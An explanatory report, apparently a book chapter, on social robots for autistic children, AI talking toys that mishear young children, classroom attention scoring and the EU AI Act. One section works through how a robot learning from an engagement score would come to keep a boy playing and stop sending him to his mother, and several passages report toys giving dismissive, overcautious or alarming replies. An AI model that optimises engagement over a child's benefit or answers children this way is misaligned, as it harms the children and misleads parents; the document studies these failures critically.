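To test whether any improvement carried over to interaction with a person, a researcher played with each child without Jibo and included six prompts, such as calling the child's name or looking towards something. The nine children with complete results had an average joint attention score of 16.9 a month before Jibo arrived, 15.7 on its first day, 20.9 on its last day and 18.2 a month later. By then, about half of the gain remained, and the score was not significantly higher than on Jibo's first day.

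The study had no control group, and the children took the same test four times. Practice alone does not explain the scores well, though, because it should have made the fourth score the highest. The researchers call the study a pilot and say they cannot separate the robot's effect from that of the rest of the system. They also cannot separate it from the effect of half an hour a day of play with a parent, which some of the children without Qrobot may have gained too.

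In *Gaze Behavior During a Long-Term, In-Home, Social Robot Intervention for Children*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati (2025) later used software on the study's videos to track where 13 children and their caregivers looked. Over the month, the children's looks at the robot became shorter, while their eye contact and joint attention with their caregivers became more frequent. A system that measured engagement by the length of those looks would have recorded a decline while the children were making the progress the researchers wanted. The falling engagement of the children who used Kiwi may likewise be a poor guide to whether they were still learning.

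The gaze results are mixed. The children's looks at their caregivers grew shorter for three weeks and lengthened only in the fourth, and the caregivers looked at the children less over the month. The software also identified the target of a look less accurately for children (88%) than for caregivers (94%).

Other studies have found a similar split. Rakhymbayeva and colleagues describe 20 sessions of robot therapy in which children's attention to the robot stayed level while their attention to a parent rose. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, a 2025 review, mentions a study in which joint attention improved while attention to the NAO robot gradually declined.

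### Whether skills carry over to people

Autistic children can transfer what they learn. *Beyond intervention into daily life* (Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine randomised trials of early therapy for social communication in which the children had learned the target skill. In eight of them, at least some of the learning carried over to other people, places or activities. If a child uses a skill only with the robot, autism alone is not enough to explain why.

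How the child practises probably matters. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 intervention studies in which the realism of the training was among the strongest predictors of transfer. Naming the emotion in a picture for Qrobot is very different from dealing with an upset sister, whereas explaining a rocket to your mother is already a conversation with a person. This may partly explain why the two home studies had such different results.

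There is little direct evidence about robots. *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* describes an experiment in which children spent five minutes with a person, five with the robot CommU and five with the person again. Autistic children followed the person's gaze better after practising with the robot, but they were tested only minutes later. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* rates the certainty of the evidence on social and communication skills as very low. It covers 34 trials on several kinds of patient, none with a low risk of bias, partly because participants can tell whether they are with a robot. *A Scoping Review of the Use of Robotics Technologies*, which covers 19 studies, leaves transfer to everyday settings to future research.

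A robot that holds a child's interest may still help the child less than an older alternative. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* describes a randomised trial in which a live dog improved children's emotional attunement and regulation more than a robot dog did, though some children responded strongly to the robot.

### A robot that learns to keep the child

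Mistaking engagement for benefit does more damage when a robot learns from the engagement score. Suppose that after each game a robot can either start another game or say, "Show your mum what you made." If it starts another game, the boy plays on and the software scores his engagement at 0.9. If it mentions his mother, he turns round to her and the score drops to 0.3. After each try, the robot updates its estimate of how well that action works:

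new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (score − old estimate)

Both estimates start at 0.5. After five tries of each action, they are 0.77 for another game and 0.37 for showing his mother. A robot that picks the action with the higher estimate will keep starting games and drop the only action that involved another person, even though the software correctly measured the boy's engagement with the robot every time.

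There is no evidence that Qrobot learned in this way. A company can get the same result without any learning software if its designers keep the features that lengthen play and cut the ones that end it.

Rewarding the robot whenever the child turns to a parent would not be safe, because the robot might learn to fail. *Calling for Backup* found that children went to fetch a person when a robot kept failing. It seems better to set some limits that learning cannot change, such as the 30-minute cap on Jibo's sessions. Meng and colleagues also propose games that need a second person, a task at the end of each activity that the child does with someone else, and sessions that get shorter over time. They want a caregiver to take over soon after the robot starts a breathing exercise to calm a child.

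### What to measure instead

The most direct test of transfer is to see how the child gets on with a person when the robot is absent. *Generalisation of Social Communication Skills by Autistic Children During Play-Based Assessments* reports a study of children's play with a parent, a teaching assistant and an unfamiliar researcher, but no robot. Children who had made gains with a parent by the middle of the study communicated better with the researcher at the end. If a robot were one of the play partners, the same method could test whether progress with the robot leads to progress with people. Repeating the assessment some months after the robot is removed would show whether the progress lasts.

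To measure children's social behaviour in everyday life, researchers could film consenting families. Coders who don't know which children have a robot could then count how often each child approaches, answers or comforts someone. Usage logs and short family diaries would show whether time with the robot replaces time with people or time watching television.

A trial should measure anxiety separately, because relieving it is worthwhile even if a child becomes no more sociable. If a boy recovers from a tantrum ten minutes sooner with the robot, his parents have a good reason to keep it.

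Scores for social motivation also depend on a judgement about how a child should behave, like the engagement labels Rizvi questions. The boy who took Qrobot into a corner when guests came may have been missing a chance to practise, or he may have been coping sensibly with a noisy room. A count of greetings would be the same in either case, so someone should also find out whether he wanted to join the guests.

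## Talking toys that misunderstand young children

Qrobot tells stories and runs quizzes. Many newer toys instead hold open-ended conversations using a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hello Barbie, an earlier talking doll, chose its answers from more than 8,000 recorded lines. Its makers could check every line before selling the doll. Because a language model composes new sentences, nobody can check them all in advance. Nobody can predict what a three-year-old will say to it, either.

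In March 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported that a talking toy had given a cheerful, dismissive reply to a child who said he was sad. The software that composed the reply seems to have received only a line of text, so the error probably did not come from misreading his face or tone of voice.

### From a child's sentence to the toy's answer

Xiao and colleagues built ToyTalk, a research system with which 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed talking versions of their own toys. It runs in a web browser, not inside a toy, but a commercial toy has to do much the same things:

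1. A microphone records the child, and speech-recognition software turns the sound into text.
2. The system combines this text with standing instructions and the recent conversation. ToyTalk's instructions put the safety rules ahead of the toy's character. The model also receives the last 12 messages and a summary of anything older.
3. The language model writes a reply. Its choice of words is partly random, so the same remark can get a different answer the next day.
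4. In some systems, a separate filter checks the text and blocks or replaces anything it classes as unsuitable.
5. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud.

Transcribing a child's speech loses sobs, laughs and long pauses unless the software passes on more than the words. Curio, the American company that makes the toy in the Cambridge study, says in *The Truth About AI Toys and Emotional Attachment* that it deletes each recording as soon as the speech has been transcribed, so its toys also appear to work from text. Such a toy has to infer a child's feelings from words alone, and one wrong word in the transcript can reverse the inference.

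Some language models process sound directly and could in principle detect that a child is crying, but the problems described earlier with judging children's feelings from their voices would still apply.

The model's short memory can also cause mistakes. Suppose a girl mentions that her hamster has died and then talks about dinosaurs for ten minutes. If the model's summary of the conversation leaves out the hamster, the toy may later cheerfully ask her whether she has any pets.

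### How much a misheard word matters

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

If a child says "I'm sad" and the software writes "you're sad", one of the two words is wrong, which is a word error rate of 50%. If it writes "I want a red bus" instead of "I want the red bus", one of five words is wrong, a rate of 20%. Over a whole conversation, both mistakes count equally, although only the first changes who is sad. A toy could therefore have a low word error rate and still be wrong about feelings fairly often.

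Even a modest rate of word errors affects many sentences. If the software gets one word in ten wrong and the errors are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9 to the power of 5) of getting a five-word sentence entirely right. With one word in five wrong, the chance is 33%. Real errors tend to cluster, so more sentences would be entirely right than this suggests, but the rest would contain more errors.

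Young children's speech is harder to transcribe than adults'. Their voices are higher, they are still learning to pronounce some sounds, and they often stop halfway through a sentence to think. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that tested several talking toys, found that they had significant problems with voice recognition and struggled with different speech patterns, which is a particular concern for children with an accent or a speech disorder. An average error rate can hide how poorly a toy recognises some children's speech. If ten children each say the same number of words, and a recogniser gets 5% wrong for nine of them and 50% wrong for the tenth, its average error rate is 9.5%.

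The toy also has to work out who is speaking. In the Cambridge study it sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. The program that separated the speakers in the Kiwi recordings had the same difficulty, even though it did not have to keep up with a live conversation.

Some toys also send parents "insights" about their child, but Common Sense Media found that these were often inaccurate. A parent who was not in the room is unlikely to notice the mistakes.

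### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

The Cambridge researchers, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, wanted to know how toys like this might affect children up to the age of five. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how they surveyed early years educators, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at children's centres in London. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage.

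The children were often affectionate towards Gabbo, hugging and kissing it and telling it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. But the toy sometimes didn't respond when they interrupted, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening. Three of its replies attracted most of the attention, and they seem to have had different causes.

#### "I'm sad"

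When a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", it answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." It then asked what to talk about next. The researchers note that this may have signalled to him that his sadness was unimportant.

According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), the toy had misheard him as saying "you're sad". This is the clearest case of a transcription error causing an error about emotion, because the toy's reply makes sense as an answer to "you're sad".

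Better speech recognition would not have fully solved the problem, though. Some young children, including some autistic children, say "you" when they mean "I". Others say that a toy is sad because they are sad themselves. Even if the toy transcribed "you're sad" perfectly, it would give the same cheerful answer in both cases. It would be safer for the toy to ask who is sad whenever a small child mentions sadness, and to suggest telling a grown-up. If the child was only pretending, the question would waste only a few seconds.

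The second half of the reply is a separate fault, because even the mistranscribed "you're sad" does not justify changing the subject. A toy that steers every conversation back to fun will tend to move on from sadness even when it has transcribed the child correctly.

#### "I love you"

When a five-year-old told the toy Gabbo "I love you", it replied with a "friendly reminder" to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". Nothing suggests that the toy misheard. Gibson told Dezeen that guardrails are important but that this was perhaps "an instance of overcompensation". Galaxus' *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support* also attributes the reply to a filter.

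A rule against romantic or sexual conversation would explain the reply. An adult who says "I love you" to a chatbot may be starting such a conversation, but a five-year-old says it to her teddy bear. A filter that ignores the speaker's age can't distinguish the two.

It isn't clear whether a separate filter substituted a fixed message or the language model generated the reply based on its safety instructions. Curio could rewrite a fixed message in a few minutes. If the model generated the reply, the wording might differ each time, and the company would have to change the instructions and test them on many similar sentences.

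People also disagree about what the toy should have said. Gibson doesn't think it should affirm love. She suggests that it call the remark sweet, say "I'm just a toy and a bot", explain that it doesn't have feelings like the child's, and invite a hug, though she would want to test this with families first. Collins (2026), in *This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go*, reports that an MIT professor wants toys to stop saying "I love you" and objects to chatbots using the first person at all. On that view even "I'm just a toy" goes too far, because the word "I" suggests that someone is there. Gibson's version seems more practical for a five-year-old who has just said something kind and is waiting for an answer.

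#### The imaginary present

A three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present. Gabbo replied, "I can't open the present", and changed the subject. The software had evidently recognised the word "present", but it lacked the context that they were pretending.

This case is awkward because the toy's reply was true. The researchers want toys to be honest about being toys, and a toy whose model is instructed not to claim abilities it lacks will naturally reply that it can't open things. But pretend play depends on saying things that both players know are false. A toy could play along without claiming anything untrue by asking the child to do the opening: "A present! Will you open it for me? What's inside?" This also keeps the child in control of the game.

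### Fourteen children are enough for a warning

The researchers kept the study small so they could watch the play in detail. The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often. The published summaries don't include how many times children mentioned a feeling or how many of those times Gabbo answered well. The researchers also observed only one toy, and its maker can change the software at any time.

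A comparison with an ordinary soft toy would have been useful. A teddy bear doesn't respond to "I'm sad" either, but the child can imagine it is listening kindly. Goodacre worries that children may confide in a talking toy instead of a grown-up and get comfort from neither. This is plausible, but testing it would mean following children at home for months. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the team's paper on the play sessions, recommends long-term research of this kind.

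Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." Christ's College, Cambridge, where Gibson is a fellow, reports that the focus groups also saw potential for children with language and communication needs. A toy that can repeat a word as often as needed could well suit a child who needs a lot of practice. But the software is also likely to transcribe these children's speech badly, so they may get the most irrelevant answers.

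The practitioners consulted for *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* thought that toys might have a role in communication, such as practising language, but that friendship was not an appropriate role. They also worried about privacy, and that only families who could afford the toys would benefit. In the survey, 69% said the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children.

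### Older children who argued back

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and a rocket called Grok, during two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025. These children were old enough to work out what was going wrong and try to fix it.

The toys went to sleep only in response to the exact phrase "go to sleep". One boy tried "go to bed", then asked whether the toy could go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The software may well have transcribed every word correctly, but it treated an ordinary way of saying "stop" as more conversation, which made the toy hard to switch off by voice.

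Other failures came from lost context or bad timing. A girl asked Grem for a story and then told it to continue, but it either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. She couldn't tell whether it was asleep, thinking or broken. She shook it, asked whether it was awake, and concluded that it did not work.

The toys also missed hostility. After a boy repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok, the toy misheard "killing Grok" as "killing rocks" and offered unrelated information. Mishearing does not explain its response to another boy, who mocked it by saying that he was in college and it was in pre-kindergarten. The toy cheerfully proposed having fun in pre-kindergarten. When children asked whether it had chocolate on its face, it answered, "my favorite candy is you". A language model can process every word of a taunt and still reply as if the taunt were friendly, especially if its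 instructions call for warmth.

Dangol and colleagues think this unfailing niceness encouraged the children to become nastier, because nothing they said had any consequences. They ask whether toys should set boundaries or signal discomfort. That could teach children about how people react, but the toy would have to distinguish an insult from a joke. A toy that wrongly told a four-year-old he had been unkind might upset him more than one that missed an insult.

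The study has limits. The children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, so they were used to testing things and saying what they thought. They played together with adults present, and some of the rudeness may have been for one another's benefit. The researchers say play at home could be quite different.

The children persisted by repeating themselves, speaking louder, holding the toy closer, rephrasing and asking adults for help. The children who used ToyTalk also tended to correct their toys and test them again when something went wrong, though few went back to change the settings. A three-year-old has fewer ways to repair a conversation. The boy who told Gabbo he was sad would have had to realise that it had misheard one small word before he could correct it.

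### A crisis message that nobody needed

Gabbo missed a child's sadness, but in November 2026 the BBC found a toy that responded to distress no one had expressed. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how a BBC Wales reporter asked a £75 plush toy, sold online as My Baby Bunny for children as young as three, how babies are made. When she asked it to define the word "sexual", it said it was sorry she felt this way and added, "I can't help with killing you". It told her to call the emergency services and to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. After she pointed out that she hadn't mentioned self-harm, it apologised.

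The toy appears to have misheard her and then applied a safety rule, roughly as intended, to the wrong words. She was an adult, whose speech should have been easier to transcribe than a toddler's. The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and companies it thought might have made it, but could not find the manufacturer. So nobody could check the transcript or explain the reply.

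Suicide is so rare among three-year-olds that almost every alarm about it would be false, as with the robots that screen for distress. A false alarm can itself do harm, because a child who asked an innocent question hears a soft toy talk about killing.

The "I love you" reply and the crisis message came from safety measures that were too crude, but loosening the filters is not an easy solution, because other toys had too few safeguards. Education Week's *Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies* (2026) reports that 27% of the toys' responses in Common Sense Media's tests were unsuitable for children. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* describes 2025 tests in which all three toys told researchers where to find dangerous objects in the house, such as matches and knives.

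A better approach is to choose replies that do little harm if the toy has misunderstood. "That sounds like a good thing to ask a grown-up. Shall we find one?" is a reasonable answer to a question about sex, a real mention of self-harm, or a garbled sentence that might have been either. The BBC also tested Curio's Grem, which answered sensitive questions in roughly this way, including one about how to run away from home. A crisis message written for adults fails even when the concern is real, because a three-year-old is unlikely to be able to follow it.

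### What the manufacturer says, and what it keeps

Curio told the BBC that child safety guides its product development. In an article on its website, the company says the Washington study showed that children readily treated its toys as social beings. It also says the toys "still needed some polishing" and that slow or inaccurate responses are normal for hardware at this stage. This summary is generous, since children in the study repeatedly failed to make the toys stop talking. The article does not mention the Cambridge study, although that study also used a Curio toy.

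Curio discloses more about its design. Its toys listen only after someone presses a button or shakes them, and stop after ten minutes without activity. The company keeps transcripts for 90 days to review quality and safety, and parents can have them deleted sooner. It acknowledges that some toys on the market act sad when a child wants to stop playing, and says that every manufacturer, including Curio, must design its toys to avoid this.

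Deleting the recordings protects children's privacy, but it makes misunderstandings hard to trace. If a boy says "I'm sad" and the software writes "you're sad", the transcript will show a child commenting on his toy and the toy reassuring him, so a reviewer would see nothing wrong. The Cambridge researchers had video of the play, which a family at home normally does not. Curio could pay some families to let it keep recordings for a short time, with the child's agreement as well as the parents', and compare them with the transcripts. That would give it an error rate for the children who use its toys.

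### Rules in Britain, Europe and the United States

The British government was still deciding how to regulate AI toys in December 2026. Its call for evidence on how toy safety rules should cover AI products had closed on 6 October. On 3 November, a group of MPs and peers asked ministers and retailers to take AI toys off sale until independent tests showed they were safe, and to ban chatbot toys for under-16s. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that 52 MPs and peers were calling for the toys' withdrawal by the end of the month. An earlier article, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

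The European Union has gone further. Stan writes that its new toy safety rules require manufacturers to assess the risks of connected toys to children's mental health. The regulation is in force, but manufacturers do not have to comply until August 2030. The EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools does not cover toys used at home.

In the United States, manufacturers tend to cite their compliance with COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. Curio, for example, says it gets parents' consent before processing any data. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* objects that compliance does not guarantee safety, because parents may not know what happens to the data after it leaves the home. Because COPPA covers only privacy, a toy could also comply fully and still tell a sad child to keep the fun going.

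The Cambridge researchers want regulators to limit how far toys can affirm friendship with young children, and they propose labels to help parents choose. They ask manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before a toy goes on sale. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* also recommends that the companies supplying the language models give access only to toy makers who can demonstrate ethical design. This could matter a good deal for toys like My Baby Bunny, because a model supplier may be able to cut off a manufacturer's account even when regulators can't find the manufacturer to fine it. According to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*, Gabbo's chatbot, for example, came from OpenAI.

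A safety label would require a demanding test. Suppose testers play a toy 300 different recordings of young children saying that they are sad, frightened or hurt, and it answers every one suitably. A toy that failed on 1% of such sentences would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99 to the power of 300), so the testers could be fairly confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. The recordings would have to include enough children with accents and speech disorders to report their results separately. The testers would also have to repeat the test after every major change to the software, since a toy may be running a different model months after a family buys it.

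Until such tests exist, the researchers advise parents to keep AI toys in shared family spaces, join in the play and talk with their children about what the toy says. A parent who is nearby can notice when the toy mishears a child, as it did with "I'm sad".

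## Attention monitoring in classrooms and the European ban

Pupils can't put away a camera above the blackboard the way a family can put away a talking toy, and the people who see the camera's scores may also mark the pupils' work. Some Chinese schools began scoring pupils' attention in about 2018. A European Union ban on inferring emotions in schools has applied since February 2025. It has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but it is not always clear how these apply to therapy robots or to aids for disabled pupils.

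### Seven expressions and a score on the wall

Reuters' *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* (2018) reported that Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, a secondary school in eastern China, had installed cameras to check that pupils were paying attention. According to Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom*, the system came from the surveillance company Hikvision and sorted behaviour into six types: reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand and lying on the desk. It also sorted faces into seven expressions, including happy, angry, scared and neutral.

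Each pupil's attention score appeared on a screen on the classroom wall. A huge screen in the hallway showed the attention level of every class, so the whole school could compare them.

According to Moon's *Pay attention at the back*, one pupil told reporters that he did not dare let his mind wander. Another told Sixth Tone that his classmates no longer dared to nap or even yawn, and that they all slept at their desks during breaks. Pupils who are concentrating on not yawning have less attention left for the lesson, even though their scores may well have risen.

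By early 2019 the school had stopped scoring expressions, and pupils lost points only for lying on the desk. Nothing in the two pupils' accounts suggests that anyone asked for their consent, and the school published no evidence that it had asked.

A rival company, Hanwang, was testing a similar system in seven schools. Its camera photographed the class once a second, and teachers and parents could see a weekly score for each pupil in an app. According to results the company's manager showed a reporter, one pupil had spent 94.08% of class time focusing, against 84.64% for the grade.

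The decimal places are misleading. The system takes 2,400 photographs in a 40-minute lesson, so it can count very finely, but it may misclassify what pupils are doing. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, gave the example of a pupil who puts his head in his desk to look for a pen. If the software classes this as distraction, taking more photographs repeats the mistake. At one of the schools, pupils unplugged the cameras before their final exams.

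### Brainwave headbands

In 2019, pupils at a primary school in Jinhua, also in eastern China, wore headbands made by BrainCo. Wang, Hong and Tai (2019) explain in *China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms* that three electrodes picked up electrical activity from the brain and software turned it into an attention score. Lessons began with a simulated rocket race, in which each pupil's rocket flew higher as their score rose. The children then kept the headbands on while the teacher's computer received alerts about their attention.

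Accounts differ on who saw the scores. A sixth-grader told Wang and colleagues that when the school's reports showed low concentration, his parents rolled their eyes or made him face the wall and think about his mistakes. BrainCo replied that teachers saw only average scores and that parents could not see the reports, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils' concentration levels*. The boy's account suggests that at least one report reached his parents.

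A teacher said that her pupils answered much more loudly with the headbands on, and that her class rose two places in the fourth-grade test rankings after half a semester. But she also said that pupils felt monitored, so they felt they had to read louder. A headband with no working electrodes might have had the same effect, and the class could have risen two places by chance.

The school stopped using the headbands after a public outcry. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily asked whether a lively child has a right to object when a machine labels him distracted. According to Sixth Tone, education officials had ordered the school to stop, although one local official said parents and teachers had been positive about the devices.

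### Counting raised heads in 2026

A recent case concerns adults, but the system measures attention in much the same way. In November 2026, a screenshot from a lecture hall at Nanjing University spread online. The university had reportedly installed cameras and analysis software in 113 rooms for about 31 million yuan, according to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026). The screenshot showed 159 students expected, 95 present and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63%.

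That rate means 88 of the 95 students present had their heads raised. As one of the system's critics pointed out, the other seven may have been reading the textbook. Some of the 88 may have been daydreaming. The rate also leaves out the 64 students who were absent, so a dull lecturer whose bored students stay away could score higher than one who attracts a full hall.

On 4 November the university said that it no longer counted raised heads. It denied that attendance would affect grades and said that the system did not recognise faces without authorisation, according to Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂"抬头率"争议* (2026). Several other Chinese universities use similar software. The headline of *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), comes from a remark that students look up only when the talk is about friendship and dating. A lecturer could raise the score by discussing those topics instead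 of teaching.

None of these accounts of the Hangzhou, Jinhua and Nanjing systems gives an accuracy figure. Attention is hard to check, because a human observer can't see what a pupil is thinking about either. The companies could have stopped lessons at random moments, asked pupils what they had been thinking about, and compared the answers with the systems' scores.

It is unclear how many schools score attention today. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, which accompanies the campaign group's November 2026 map, cites reports of facial recognition in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. The Indian state of Karnataka plans to take attendance by face scan in more than 52,000 schools and link the system to free school meals. These figures cover facial recognition for any purpose, including opening doors, so the number of schools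 that score attention could be much smaller.

Constructor Tech's *Camera-Based AI in UK Classrooms* (2026) found no publicly verified case of a British school or university routinely using cameras to score engagement. EdTech Magazine (2026) lists engagement detection among the early capabilities now appearing in American classrooms.

### What Article 5(1)(f) forbids

The EU's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses outright, in Article 5, and puts conditions on others that it calls high-risk. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

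1. A company sells the system or puts it into service for the purpose, or someone uses it.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an education institution.
4. Its purpose is neither medical nor safety.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

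The guidelines add a fifth condition, taken from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, that the inference must be based on biometric data. These are data about a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice, posture, eye movements, heartbeat, typing rhythm or brain signals. The headbands in Jinhua and the cameras in Hangzhou would therefore both have met this condition, but software that judges the mood of a written text would not.

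A court might define biometric data more narrowly. EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if they can identify a particular person, and the AI Act's preamble says to interpret the term in the light of that law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that this narrower definition would leave many emotion-reading systems outside the ban. A camera that scored posture but could not tell pupils apart might be one such system.

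The term "education institution" covers public and private institutions that teach pupils of any age, online or in person. Under the guidelines, for example, someone may privately use a language-learning app that infers emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. By the same reasoning, parents could buy a home tutoring robot like Kiwi with software that inferred their child's mood, but a school could not set sessions with it as homework.

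#### Is attention an emotion?

The Act's preamble gives examples of emotions, including happiness, shame and satisfaction. Attention is not among them, and people don't ordinarily call it an emotion.

The European Commission treats attention as an emotion for the purpose of the EU ban on emotion recognition in schools. Its guidelines prohibit schools from using emotion recognition to "infer the interest and attention of students". They also mention monitoring learners' attention or engagement as a use of the technology, and they rule out assessing students' motivation. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, goes further and lists a system that monitors students' attention as an example of what the ban covers. Schools in the EU should therefore assume that the ban covers attention and engagement scores based on faces, gaze, posture or brain signals.

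A company could still dispute this in court. The Commission's example is about "an emotion recognition AI system", and the company could argue that its product is not one because it measures attention. The guidelines also allow a school to track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software does not also infer anxiety or other emotions. Under the guidelines, detecting a smile, a frown or a head movement is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

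A heads-up rate is a difficult case for this reason. The software detects only raised heads, but staff who use the rate to find out which lectures bore students are inferring their state of mind. The ban probably applies to that use, because under the guidelines, it matters how a detected gesture is used. It probably would not apply if the school used the count only to find out how many seats were occupied.

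#### Medical and safety reasons

The European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a CE-marked medical device, one whose maker has declared that it meets the EU's rules. Checking general wellbeing does not qualify, and the Commission's guidelines rule out systems that detect depression in schools. Software that screened pupils' faces and voices for low wellbeing, which the Cambridge researchers hope to build, would therefore probably be illegal in EU schools. A robot that only recorded pupils' answers to a questionnaire would not be, because the answers aren't biometric data.

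Safety means protecting life and health, not property. A school has to show that it has an explicit need and that no less intrusive method would work. It must also limit how long and on whom it uses the system, and it may not reuse the data for anything else. A wristband that warned staff of a particular boy's self-injury might meet these conditions, but giving one to every pupil would not.

The guidelines also say that emotion recognition may assist students with autism under the medical exception, and a footnote explains that such systems could help pupils understand other people's emotions. A device that tells an autistic girl that her classmate is annoyed fits this description, but the example doesn't clearly cover a therapy robot that tells a teacher that the girl is annoyed.

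### Four systems under the rule

The table gives the most likely answer for each system if it is used in the EU.

| System | Does the ban apply? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that scores a class's attention | Almost certainly | Systems that report only posture, or one figure for the whole room |
| Therapy robot that reads emotions in a clinic | No | Staff who are also in view |
| The same robot in a special school | Yes, unless the medical exception applies | Whether the activity is therapy or teaching |
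| Toy that judges mood from words | Probably not | Whether a transcript of speech counts as biometric data |

The guidelines exclude from the ban systems that measure the general noise or mood of a crowd, because these don't infer the emotions of any particular person. For example, a microphone that measured how noisy a classroom was would be excluded. If a school asked for one attention figure for the whole class, a camera that produced it by scoring 40 pupils and averaging the results would still fall under the ban, because it would have scored each pupil first.

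The ban doesn't apply to the clinic's use of the software on children because the clinic isn't an education institution, and the guidelines specifically mention care robots in the medical field as out of scope. But the ban also covers workplaces, and the clinic is the therapist's workplace, so it has to take care that software pointed at a child does not also assess the therapist.

Using the robot may become illegal if staff move it to a special school, even if its software stays the same. A therapist there might be able to rely on the medical exception when treating a child for a documented need with a robot that is a CE-marked medical device, but a teacher using the same robot for a group lesson on taking turns probably could not. Many activities in a special school combine therapy and teaching, and the guidelines do not say where therapy ends.

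The school could also keep the robot and switch off the emotion reading. A touchscreen can detect whether a child has waited for a turn, as in DREAM, without inferring feelings. The school might not lose much, given how badly the QAMQOR models performed on new children.

The ban doesn't apply to the toy at home. If a nursery used it, the answer would depend on whether the toy worked from biometric data. The guidelines exempt inference from written text, but their example is an article, whereas the toy's transcript begins as a recording of a child's voice. A toy that passes on only words is probably still outside the ban. If it also detected sobs or an unhappy tone, it would be using the voice itself, and a nursery could not use it.

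Another part of Article 5 applies to toys everywhere, including at home. It bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.

### What high-risk status requires

Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is still high-risk under the Act, so the clinic's robot will have to meet many requirements. The manufacturer has to identify and reduce risks throughout the product's life. It has to use training and test data that represent the people the robot is meant for, keep technical documentation, and ensure that the robot logs its operation. The instructions have to state how accurate the system is.

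This would give clinics an accuracy figure, which pupils in Hangzhou and Jinhua never had, but it may overstate how accurate the system is for new children. The Act does not itself require a test on children whose recordings were not used to train the system. Unless technical standards require one, a manufacturer could report the accuracy from a random split, which in QAMQOR was far higher than the accuracy for new children.

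The Act also requires human oversight. The manufacturer must design the robot so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the robot and stop it. The clinic must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

In DREAM, the supervisor couldn't see the child's eyes directly. Oversight like this might look adequate in the documents but still fail to correct a wrong judgement about gaze. A clinic would do better to check whether its supervisor notices mistakes.

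These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU then amended the Act. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the date for emotion recognition and other stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. A therapy robot could belong to both groups, so its manufacturer would need legal advice about which date applies.

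The delay does not affect the ban, which was already in force, or the duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A clinic whose robot analyses children's emotions must therefore already tell their families, but it will not have to meet the Act's oversight requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments do simplify some obligations for smaller organisations. This may help the small companies and research groups that build therapy robots.

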